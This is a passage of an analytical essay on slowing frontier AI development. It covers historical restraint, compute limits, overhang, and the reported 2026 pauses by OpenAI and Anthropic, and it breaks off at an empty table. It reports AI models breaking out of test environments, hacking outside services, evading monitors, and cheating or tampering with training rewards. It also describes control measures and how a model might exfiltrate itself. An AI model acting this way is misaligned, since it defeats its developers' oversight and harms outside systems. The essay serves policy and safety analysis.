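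These countries show that a society can give up a valuable technology for a generation or more, even when doing so is a mistake, but not that the delay makes the technology safer. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* argues that restraint also made engineers slower to learn how to build nuclear plants cheaply and safely, because countries built fewer plants and tried fewer designs. Until about 1970, each doubling of nuclear capacity had cut construction costs by a steady fraction.

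The same problem is worse in solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts puts the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the global benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. No large country has done it, partly because nobody knows whether the risks are small. Research might settle this, but most climate scientists oppose it, which makes it harder to fund, and environmental groups campaign against individual experiments.

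This restraint has weakened. Scientists largely avoided the subject of solar geoengineering for about three decades, until a prominent researcher broke the taboo in 2006. Within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* (Talati, 2025) describes growing investment and wider attention from policymakers. A taboo can delay research for decades, but it may leave people poorly prepared when interest returns.

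An AI pause could fail in the same way if it stopped safety experiments along with capability research. The nuclear and geoengineering cases are much stronger evidence for a slowdown that lets researchers keep studying existing systems.

### When one violation matters

Germline editing makes changes to human DNA that children inherit. According to Asimov's *The Biorisk Question*, more than 70 countries have outlawed it. A researcher in China did it anyway, and the authorities arrested him. The ban could survive because his violation affected only a few people.

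With most earlier technologies, total harm grew roughly in proportion to how many instances were built. Someone who worries about nuclear waste probably thinks two power plants are about twice as bad as one, so a rule that prevents most plants removes most of the harm. But AI Impacts points out that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. In that case, even a rule that works as well as nuclear regulation would not be good enough, though it could still provide valuable time by delaying the first violation.

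### The cases that researchers didn't choose

These examples make restraint look easier than it is, because the researchers picked them for being cases of restraint. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of the harm to others. Such a collection can show that restraint is possible but not how often it succeeds, since a list of ten successes would look the same whether people had tried twelve times or a thousand.

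Some important attempts at restraint have also failed. The Soviet Union signed the treaty against biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme to develop them. Carlsmith compares this with the difficulty of checking whether a rival state is secretly working on AI algorithms. Without good inspections, a country can break a treaty in secret while the countries that comply stop their work.

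The past cases also differ from AI in who would have made money. Much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which a power company can't sell. Vaccine makers might not have earned much more if trials that deliberately infect volunteers had brought Covid vaccines to market a month earlier. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show people resisting a strong temptation. Society gave up a great deal, but the companies and officials who decided may have given up much less. AI companies can keep more of the value they create, so they have more reason to resist a slowdown.

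Heninger is more optimistic. In *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, he argues that ordinary regulation could hold back AI for decades without a global police state, while the rest of the economy keeps growing. A reader replied that AI's benefits are much easier to obtain than nuclear power's, since a company can train and release a model within a year and perhaps break even a few years later, and that politicians will therefore find it harder to support strict rules.

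The reader's objection is strong, and the ease of copying AI models makes it stronger. A trained model is a file that someone can steal or publish, which isn't possible with a reactor. Construction of a nuclear plant is also obvious, while a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine.

Chips are the most promising thing for regulators to control, at least for as long as dangerous AI needs a lot of them. The most advanced chips depend on a few companies, such as ASML, which makes the machines for producing them, and TSMC, which manufactures them. Developers also need large data centres that use a great deal of power.

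### How a compute limit wears out

Developers need less computing power each year to reach the same performance, because algorithms improve. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the necessary compute halves about every eight months (uncertainty range 5 to 14 months), a gain of 2.8-fold a year. Other estimates of the yearly gain go as high as about 60-fold.

Suppose the leading developer pauses and a rogue group has a tenth of its compute. At the central estimate, the group could match the leader's existing system in a little over two years, but uncertainty in the halving time means it could take anywhere from 17 months to almost four years. With a hundredth of the compute, the central estimate is about four and a half years.

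A government that limits how much compute anyone may use to train a model has the same problem. If a dangerous model needs D units of compute today, the limit is C, and efficiency improves g-fold a year, the limit stops being enough after

t = log(D / C) / log(g) years.

The last column below expresses this as a limit on chips. The limit starts at 100,000 chips for a training run of fixed length, and the government tightens it to keep the same level of capability out of reach.

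| Yearly efficiency gain | Limit lasts, if set at a tenth of the dangerous amount | Limit lasts, if set at a hundredth | Limit needed after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | about 410 chips |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years | 1 chip |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 1.1 years | far less than one chip |

If efficiency improves 3-fold a year, a government that starts with a wide safety margin and regularly tightens the limit could keep it working for several years. At 10-fold, the limit would soon cover hardware that ordinary people own, and enforcing it would become impractical. A limit that never changes is a poor choice at any of these rates.

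The table assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same pace during the restriction, but they might not. Carlsmith expects progress to slow if fewer people work on AI and researchers have less compute for experiments. But AI that automates research could speed it up.

Governments could try to restrict algorithmic research. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that a determined government could do this within its own borders, since countries already ban some kinds of research on biological and chemical weapons. But one country can't easily check what researchers in another are doing. He worries that the surveillance needed to rule out secret projects would itself be frightening, much more so than inspecting data centres.

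He concludes that a large coalition of countries could probably prevent extremely dangerous AI for at least a few years, and perhaps much longer, by controlling compute. He doubts it could do so for decades. Even a few years would be very valuable, because the first years of extra safety research are likely to be the most productive.

### What accumulates during a pause

How large an overhang a pause leaves, and so how far AI could jump when it ends, depends on which inputs keep growing.

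If compute quadruples during a one-year pause, as in Gan's model, and efficiency improves 3-fold, developers end the pause with 12 times the effective compute they started with. The next table shows how the total changes if some of this growth slows or stops.

| During the pause | Growth in chips | Growth in efficiency | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything continues | 4 times | 3 times | 12 times |
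| Algorithms improve at half the usual pace | 4 times | 1.7 times | 7 times |
| Companies also stop adding chips | None | 1.7 times | 1.7 times |

Even in the first row, developers can't get further than they would have without the pause, since they would have had the same chips and algorithms anyway. The danger is that they could get there suddenly, skipping the intermediate models they might otherwise have trained and learned from during the year. This is a serious objection if sudden jumps are especially dangerous, but it is no reason to think a pause makes powerful AI arrive sooner.

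The design of a pause affects how much overhang builds up for a later jump in capabilities. If companies must use all their compute to serve customers, they can keep earning money and buying chips. They can also store up training data and ideas tested on small models. This is probably the easiest kind of pause for companies to accept, but it leaves the largest overhang. A pause that also stops companies from adding chips would leave a much smaller one, but would cost them more.

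Other inputs would stop or slow in either case. Researchers couldn't learn which methods work at the largest scale, because that takes frontier training runs. They would also lose any help that stronger models would have given them. If the pause lasted for years, investors and talented people might move to other industries.

History offers some evidence both for and against a sudden jump in progress after restraint ends. Countries that stopped building reactors didn't accumulate cheap, advanced designs that they could suddenly use, because engineers learn much of what they know by building. Geoengineering research grew very quickly after the taboo ended, but this is weak evidence of a dangerous jump because papers are much easier to produce than working technology. AI Impacts is very uncertain about how much restricting AI releases would slow the development of dangerous systems, since developers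 may be able to make progress with little deployment.

The efficiency estimates can't settle the question because they come from years in which researchers had more and more compute for experiments. Comparing researchers who have lost access to frontier compute with those who still have it would be more informative. If the first group keeps finding improvements just as quickly, the overhang argument is strong. If their progress slows sharply, the overhang from a pause would consist mostly of chips, which governments can count and control.

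The AI Futures Project worries about overhang mainly under an international agreement, which could last much longer than a US-only pause and then collapse.

### Followers who copy the leader

A pause by the leader would also slow its followers if they depend on copying it. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, and that China would take about a year to close that gap if American development stopped. These estimates imply that, without new American work to copy, Chinese developers would move at only a third to two thirds of their usual speed.

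The mechanism is plausible. Copying something that already works is much easier than inventing it, and nuclear weapons are a historical parallel. Heninger counts about ten countries that have them, but thinks only the United States and France developed them independently.

But the year is an untested estimate. If China could keep up its usual pace without American models to copy, the United States would lose its lead well before a year-long pause ended. A government relying on this effect should therefore track how fast its rivals are progressing and be ready to change course.

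Better security would make the effect stronger. The AI Futures Project suggests that if American companies slowed down and used the time to protect their models from theft, they might end up with a larger lead at the most dangerous levels of capability than if they had raced. Open-weight models make this harder because anyone can download them, including people who could never have built them. If the leading companies pause, a capability stays out of general reach only until an open-weight developer matches it.

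Export controls on chips are another way to slow followers, but how much they have delayed China can't be inferred from the size of the American lead, because the lead also reflects differences in money and talent, and copying shrinks it. A rough calculation can still estimate the delay. Suppose controls leave a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips, and each year both sides' compute grows fourfold and their algorithms improve threefold. Effective compute then grows 12-fold a year, so the follower is about 11 months behind. With a third of the leader's chips, it is about five months behind.

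On these assumptions, even severe chip controls delay a follower by only months. If the leader stopped completely, the follower would catch up within those months, unless its own progress depended on the leader's work. The controls are therefore most useful for giving the leader time to slow down, and they help least if the follower can copy the finished model.

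## What happened when AI companies paused in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading AI companies, both paused parts of their work in 2026, mostly because their models had got into computer systems they were supposed to leave alone. The pauses were short, and each company set its own terms. They are still the closest thing yet to a trial of slowing frontier AI development.

### Promises before the summer

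Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Anthropic made the change when it updated its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing increasingly dangerous models. In June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, it said that a pause by one company would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going. A meaningful pause would require several well-resourced companies to agree on when to start, when to resume and who would oversee it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI also didn't want any single company to decide the pace of AI.

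This reasoning is sound when a company has its own models under control and worries about everyone else's. It is much weaker when the company's own models are the problem, because the company can use a pause to fix a fault that would otherwise remain, whatever rivals do. Anthropic's old promise covered roughly this case. Without such a promise, a company can still stop, as both did that summer, but it can also choose not to when stopping would be expensive.

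### OpenAI's two weeks in August

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Astra played no part in the attack, but early tests suggested that it might be able to break into well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let them resume case by case. It disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that it had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and developers reward good results. The largest planned reinforcement learning run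 was still on hold. Smaller runs, evaluations, other research and product work continued. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company moved resources into safety.

Much of the work went into isolating AI agents from the internet and from each other. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, with detectors that now inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should stop the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the compute needed to run the models it covers. With a fixed amount of compute, a company would get about a sixth less done, so the safeguards slow development slightly even after the pause ends.

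OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold. The company had said it wanted to test its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment before resuming, but it both wrote the requirements and judged whether it had met them.

OpenAI tested its models with traps based on the Hugging Face attack, each giving the model a chance to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none. The pause explains little of this improvement, because OpenAI attributes it to several long-running projects. Some of these changed pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of data.

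### Eleven days in September

About three weeks after the large run restarted, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. They also found mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. Together, these let the agents move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI patched the software and tightened its network restrictions before it resumed training.

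This is good evidence that a company can find real faults during a short pause. It is also evidence that OpenAI ended the August pause too early, or at least without a demanding enough test, since its agents could still get out of an environment it had spent weeks hardening. After the September repairs, the company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but this does not rule out routes that take more effort.

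Outsiders know less than OpenAI does about whether the repairs worked. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, had found several other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told both organisations it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but neither had verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

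OpenAI disclosed the resumption on 23 October, about three weeks after it happened. Such a delay matters little when a company pauses to repair its own systems, but it could undermine a joint pause. Fudenberg and Koh's models suggest that restraint is harder to sustain when a rival can restart unnoticed.

In late September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 by early December, so withholding Astra held up new releases only briefly.

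### Anthropic's partial pauses

On 30 July, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had switched off the models' usual safeguards for the tests, and an outside evaluator had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. A few days later, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another incident from its own testing.

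According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company halted outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly halted its own. For several weeks it also paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises. Most of this training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments stayed off until staff could review them or Anthropic had a better detector. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a critic judged this pause smaller than OpenAI's.

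Anthropic used the time to build a system that recognises when a model is trying to break out of a test, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It built a similar detector for use during training. Outside evaluators could resume once they agreed to seal their test environments, tell models explicitly what was off limits and monitor each run as it happened.

A longer interruption had come in April, before any of these incidents became public. Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could check them, and some rewarded models for cheating. The company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn without doing the work.

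Anthropic later tested whether such faults matter. It trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own rewards. It did so to a greater degree than the model before this training and several publicly available Claude models.

The experiment is the best evidence from 2026 that the work done in a pause can make a model safer, because it changed the training and compared the results. But the April freeze probably achieved less than the experiment suggests, because without the freeze a production model would have trained on a mixture of sound and faulty environments. The freeze also left some faults in place. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings, and it suspects that the remaining flaws contributed to the summer's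 incidents.

### A delay without an incident

On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said no incident had caused it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities work to safety and security, and more than 100 others would follow. The company had dealt with over 18,000 vulnerabilities in its own systems and was moving sensitive training onto isolated computers. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expected it to make up some of the lost time. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

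Anthropic acted before training a more capable model, which is closer to what supporters of a slowdown want than a shutdown after an accident. The company also put general release of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a mocking account of the announcement. But it had released two frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier that month, as the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* points out.

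### What rivals did

A few days before OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were strong enough that it didn't need to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described the two companies as diverging. But Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported two weeks later that Anthropic had paused some training as well. The two companies had probably been holding back similar work at the same time while appearing to disagree about whether to. This was a wasted opportunity if they were in a stag hunt, where each side will slow down only if it expects the other to.

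Anthropic and its competitors kept announcing more powerful models in the autumn, as Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* notes. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. There is no sign that any rival stopped because OpenAI had.

The pauses would be hard to detect in any public measure of frontier progress. These measures score finished models, which companies release weeks or months apart, so a two-week delay looks much like an ordinary late release. OpenAI said its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not publish how long the delays were.

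OpenAI's revenue is no better as a measure. It was about $50 billion a year at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and almost 20 percent below the company's forecast. People familiar with the matter largely blamed the weak reception of GPT-6.2, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). The shortfall could make OpenAI less willing to pause again, whatever its cause.

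### Did the pauses reduce the risk?

The pauses show that a leading company can stop important training for a couple of weeks without a law, a treaty or a rival's agreement. They are little evidence of whether it could stop for a year. During a two-week pause, customers still have the existing models, investors hardly notice and the engineers have plenty of repairs to do, but a year-long pause could let rivals overtake the company.

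Under Gan's model, OpenAI's two pauses might have reduced catastrophic risk only slightly, even if they had delayed the whole frontier by their combined 25 days while safety research continued at its usual pace. At the productivity Gan fitted to the AI Futures Project's example, that delay would remove about 7 percent of the later hazard and lower a 75 percent risk of catastrophe to about 72.5 percent. This assumption is generous, because only one company paused and it stopped only some of its work. It would be impossible to tell from later events whether a difference that small was real.

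The calculation could also miss the main benefit. Closing a hole that agents could escape through may matter more than 25 days of average research, if a dangerous model would otherwise have used it.

A fall in the number of incidents would be some evidence of progress, but companies find more incidents when they look harder. Since OpenAI began reviewing its agents' behaviour after the July attack, it has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by those agents. That number depends on how badly the agents behaved and how thoroughly OpenAI searched. Anthropic also warns that monitoring becomes harder to improve as models advance, so a year with few reported incidents might be less reassuring if the models are stronger.

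### Amodei's case for pacing

The July letter from AI company employees, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked for the tools to slow down, not for an immediate pause. Some of Anthropic's senior leaders signed it. At the end of August, Anthropic said the world would benefit if the industry adopted a lawful, verifiable way to coordinate its pace as soon as possible.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and called for slower progress in capabilities, because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and the Hugging Face attack had shown him what a group of misaligned agents could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group might take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

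His plan has three steps. First, each company would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, to check whether it kept its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democracies would try to reach agreement with authoritarian states. He also wants to keep advanced chips from China and protect American models from theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

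Amodei thinks the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. He writes that studying the alignment of 2023 models was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these problems directly. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

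This is a reason to slow down late, once there are systems worth studying, and it agrees with Bostrom's expectation that safety research will become more productive then. The April freeze and the September escape tests give it some support, since in both cases researchers found important faults in systems they already had. But they found them in weeks, so these cases can't show that research would still be as useful after a year. Amodei hopes for years, and OpenAI's two pauses together lasted about a fifteenth of one year.

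### Who agreed and who refused

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised to admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but said research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities would help prevent misuse by customers but would not address Amodei's first concern, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

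Punto Informatico reports that six METR researchers have had access to new Claude models since mid-October. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises the commitment but says the companies haven't given evaluators everything "employee-like access" implies, partly to protect their intellectual property. If he is right, the evaluators are less able to verify a slowdown than the plan requires.

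Governments were less receptive. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and Beijing said the proposal came from a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, also implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

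IFP's proposal is easier for sceptics to support because it takes effect only above a risk threshold, which they may doubt AI research will ever reach. But they may also dispute any measurement indicating that the threshold has been crossed.

By October, Altman was briefing OpenAI's staff on three pacing proposals the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* expressed doubt that all frontier developers could agree on one.

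### Fourteen days or ninety

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed putting such limits into law. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large and he believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined. Anyone who would support one on those terms should put most of their effort into making an agreement enforceable, but enforcement isn't the main obstacle for people who would still object.

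Amodei's proposed law would require risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators. Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further, and wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of this waiting period that exempts safety research.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. Waiting 14 days each time would add 84 days in total, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add a year to a year and a half, close to the extra time Amodei wants. The real delay would be shorter in both cases because the company could keep doing capability research with its previous model. The AI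 Futures Project's lag on research models is about 20 times as long as Anthropic's.

Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of a video start-up, objects to the law. He argues that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off, and that rules only rich companies can afford to follow would protect those companies from competition. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to do more than slow AI down, and have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Amodei within hours, suggesting flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become.

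Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, which may help Amodei's proposal, but Trump can veto any law they pass. Until there is a law, each company decides how long to wait. Anthropic will have to decide in January, two months after a stock market listing that raised $81.3 billion.

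## Plans for stopping at an intermediate level

The pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, but several groups have drafted plans for keeping AI below superintelligence for years or decades, with governments checking that nobody goes further. The groups disagree about the capability level at which the race should stop.

### A window between useful and uncontrollable

Stopping at an intermediate level makes sense if AI could do much of the work of making stronger systems safe before it could defeat its developers' precautions and take power. Stopping can work at any level between these two thresholds. If the dangerous threshold comes first, there is no good place to stop, and each step towards the useful one only adds danger.

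Stopping at an intermediate level requires an AI that is capable enough to do useful research but not capable enough to escape human control. People can widen this range at both ends. Better security raises the upper limit, because an AI that could break out of an ordinary data centre might fail to break out of a sealed one. Better ways of checking an AI's research reduce the capability needed for it to be useful, because people can then use work from systems they don't fully trust. But nobody has measured either limit, and a developer may discover the upper one only by crossing it.

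AI at this level could help with more than alignment. Systems as good as top scientists could develop medicines, fix software flaws before attackers find them and design the monitoring equipment a treaty needs. They might also help governments find terms that both sides could accept. In Bostrom's models, holding at this level is also better because safety research speeds up, and a longer hold is better if medicine improves.

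### Plan A

The most detailed plan of this kind is Plan A, presented as a year-by-year story in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the group, published it with five co-authors in July 2026. They recommend its policies and try to predict what would follow if governments adopted them, but they don't expect governments to do so. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the US government in the story makes only good choices, while other countries pursue their own interests and cheat when it benefits them.

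In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing, about a year before AI would have fully automated AI research. The group thinks China might accept because it shares many American worries and is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. The dates below come from the Japanese trade publication ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* (2026).

| Period | What happens |
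|---|---|
| 2029 | Companies stop developing new models but keep running existing ones |
| By 2030 | Most countries join a consortium that governs AI development |
| 2030–2035 | Capability rises in stages to the level of top human experts |
| 2035–2039 | The cap stays there while researchers work on alignment |
| From 2040 | Governments relax the cap if the new methods have proved safe, and superintelligence follows |

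The agreement doesn't require the United States and China to trust each other. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, mostly in places where one of the two governments has a great deal of influence. The governments would let the factories sell only to licensed customers. They would trace existing chips through sales records and move them into data centres open to the other side's inspectors, where monitoring devices would show each government what the other was doing with its chips. Alexander says the devices would take one or two years to get ready, so work on them would have to start by 2028 at the latest.

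Existing companies would keep competing under the cap and could train and sell models up to the permitted level. People everywhere could use those models. The United States and China would raise the cap at the same time and at the same rate.

Plan A also requires companies to make all their AI research public. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a 2026 blog post, describes the plan as an arms control deal and supports transparency because it would let people learn which developments are frightening and stop pursuing them. If one laboratory found that a training method made models deceptive, the others would know. Transparency would also make it harder for a government to train a model to be secretly loyal to that government.

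Publishing everything lets followers catch up, and the group wants that. In the story, dozens of companies around the world reach the frontier, so no single one can dominate the rest. Governments also place their newest data centres where the other side could reach and destroy them. A country that broke the agreement could expect to lose the chips it would need to benefit from breaking it. The group calls this mutually assured compute destruction. It resembles the deterrence that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed, but here the deterrence protects an agreement instead of replacing one.

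### Keeping the experts in the box

During the hold, millions or billions of AIs as capable as top experts would work on alignment and most other problems. Plan A relies on control, which means preventing these AIs from doing serious harm even if they try to. AIs from other companies and countries would watch them and report anything suspicious to people. Developers would keep the models' written reasoning readable, since they would no longer be under pressure to sacrifice readability for speed. They would also create misaligned models on purpose, under strict isolation, to study how they behave. People would be ready to bargain with any AI that escaped.

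Data centres would send out so little data that stealing a model over the network would take decades. At 10 kilobytes a second, a 10-terabyte model would take about 32 years to leave. Such a limit is easy to arrange for a research facility but much harder for a data centre that serves the public. A million people receiving text at 200 bytes a second each would need 200 megabytes a second, enough to send out the whole model in 14 hours if it could hide itself in ordinary answers. The plan would probably have to separate the AIs that do sensitive research from those that serve customers, or depend on monitors that could recognise hidden data.

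To end the hold, researchers would need methods that reliably produce honest and benevolent AI, and ways to verify that these methods had worked. In the story, they get both around 2040. Governments then give AIs the final say over a few critical matters, such as launching nuclear weapons, while people keep running everyday policy. Superintelligence has to meet a higher standard. In the story, it arrives soon after the handover, but Alexander thinks that if the trusted AIs asked to wait until 2100, people should let them.

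These goals are reasonable, but nobody has said what test result would show that an AI was honest enough to guard nuclear weapons, or which officials would judge it.

### Why not race, or shut everything down?

The AI Futures Project doubts that the winner of a race would have much of a lead, or would use it to slow down. If the winner's AI obeyed, a handful of people, or even one, would control the world's only superintelligences for some months. Racing could also cause a war, because countries that expected to lose might attack the leader's data centres before it won.

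Plan A doesn't claim to be safe. It gives a 5 to 20 percent chance that anything like it will happen. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under the plan at roughly 15 percent, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with him.

Suppose, for illustration, that racing carries a 50 percent risk. Adopting Plan A would then reduce that risk by 35 percentage points. A campaign that raised the chance of adoption from 5 to 20 percent would reduce the overall risk by about 5 points. A much weaker policy that was certain to pass would achieve about the same reduction by cutting the risk from 50 to 45 percent. So the plan that would reduce risk the most if adopted may not be the best one to campaign for. The group seems to accept this, since *Additional research for Plan A* (2026) invites others to write scenarios for plans that are less desirable but easier to carry out.

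Plan S in *AI 2040* is a complete and lasting pause. The unofficial *Executive summary* (2026) objects that the pause would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, perhaps at a worse moment for international relations. It also objects that the longer the pause lasted, the more likely it would be that someone had secretly built superintelligence.

Arms control gives some support to the first objection. The Iran nuclear deal survived for about two years, and Russia suspended the last major nuclear treaty with the United States in 2023, before it expired in 2026. If an agreement has the same chance of collapsing every year, these are the chances that it lasts:

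| Yearly chance of collapse | Lasts 11 years | Lasts 30 years | Lasts 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | 55% | 36% |
| 5% | 57% | 21% | 8% |
| 10% | 31% | 4% | 0.5% |

Plan A covers the 11 years from the 2029 agreement to 2040. It is far more likely to last long enough than a plan that needs 50 years, but only if alignment can be solved in 11 years. If it can't, Plan A needs the extra decades too.

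### The hidden chips

Secret projects threaten every plan in which countries limit their AI development. According to Alexander, the group estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips and that a country training AI on the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

The second estimate depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. A project with 1.5 percent of a country's chips has about 1/67 of its compute. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, in a little under four years the project could train a model that would require all of the country's chips today. If a dangerous model needed a hundred times that much compute, the project could train it in eight years. Even the smaller model would stay out of reach for ten years only if efficiency improved by no more than about 50 percent a year.

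This rough check suggests that counting chips isn't enough, though the group's own analysis models secret projects in more detail. Plan A includes measures to slow progress in algorithms, and they have to work well, even though the plan's rule that research be made public would let any secret project use each published improvement. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and are still substantially uncertain.

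Some readers of the plan want the opposite rule, under which only vetted researchers could share advanced results. That would slow the spread of discoveries but prevent the public from judging whether the systems were safe. Another weakness is that if American and Chinese officials both learned of a method for building superintelligence on a few chips, each government could use it in secret, and neither could be sure the other hadn't.

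Plan A has an advantage over a shutdown in dealing with secret AI projects. Under Plan A, a secret project with 100,000 chips would be tiny compared with the legal AI industry, whose models could help detect it and defend against it. After a shutdown in which everyone else had dismantled their data centres, the same 100,000 chips could make their owner the strongest AI power in the world.

### Two lower stopping points

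In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, would forbid AI systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable all at once. He would still allow a protein-folding program, which is extremely capable but does one thing, and a self-driving car, which acts on its own but only on the road. He would also allow general assistants that people direct closely, but would stop short of AI that can replace people in all areas.

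He would back this up with limits on the compute used to train and run a model, enforced partly through chips that could report their location and require permission to run. Developers of systems that combined all three properties would also face strict legal liability for harm.

Proposed treaties to halt AI development would stop it at an even lower capability level. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher and colleagues draft a treaty that would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people could build it safely. They don't expect governments to sign it right away, so they also lay out stages that lead up to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would go at least as far. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they propose that nobody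 should own more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

| | Plan A | Aguirre | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
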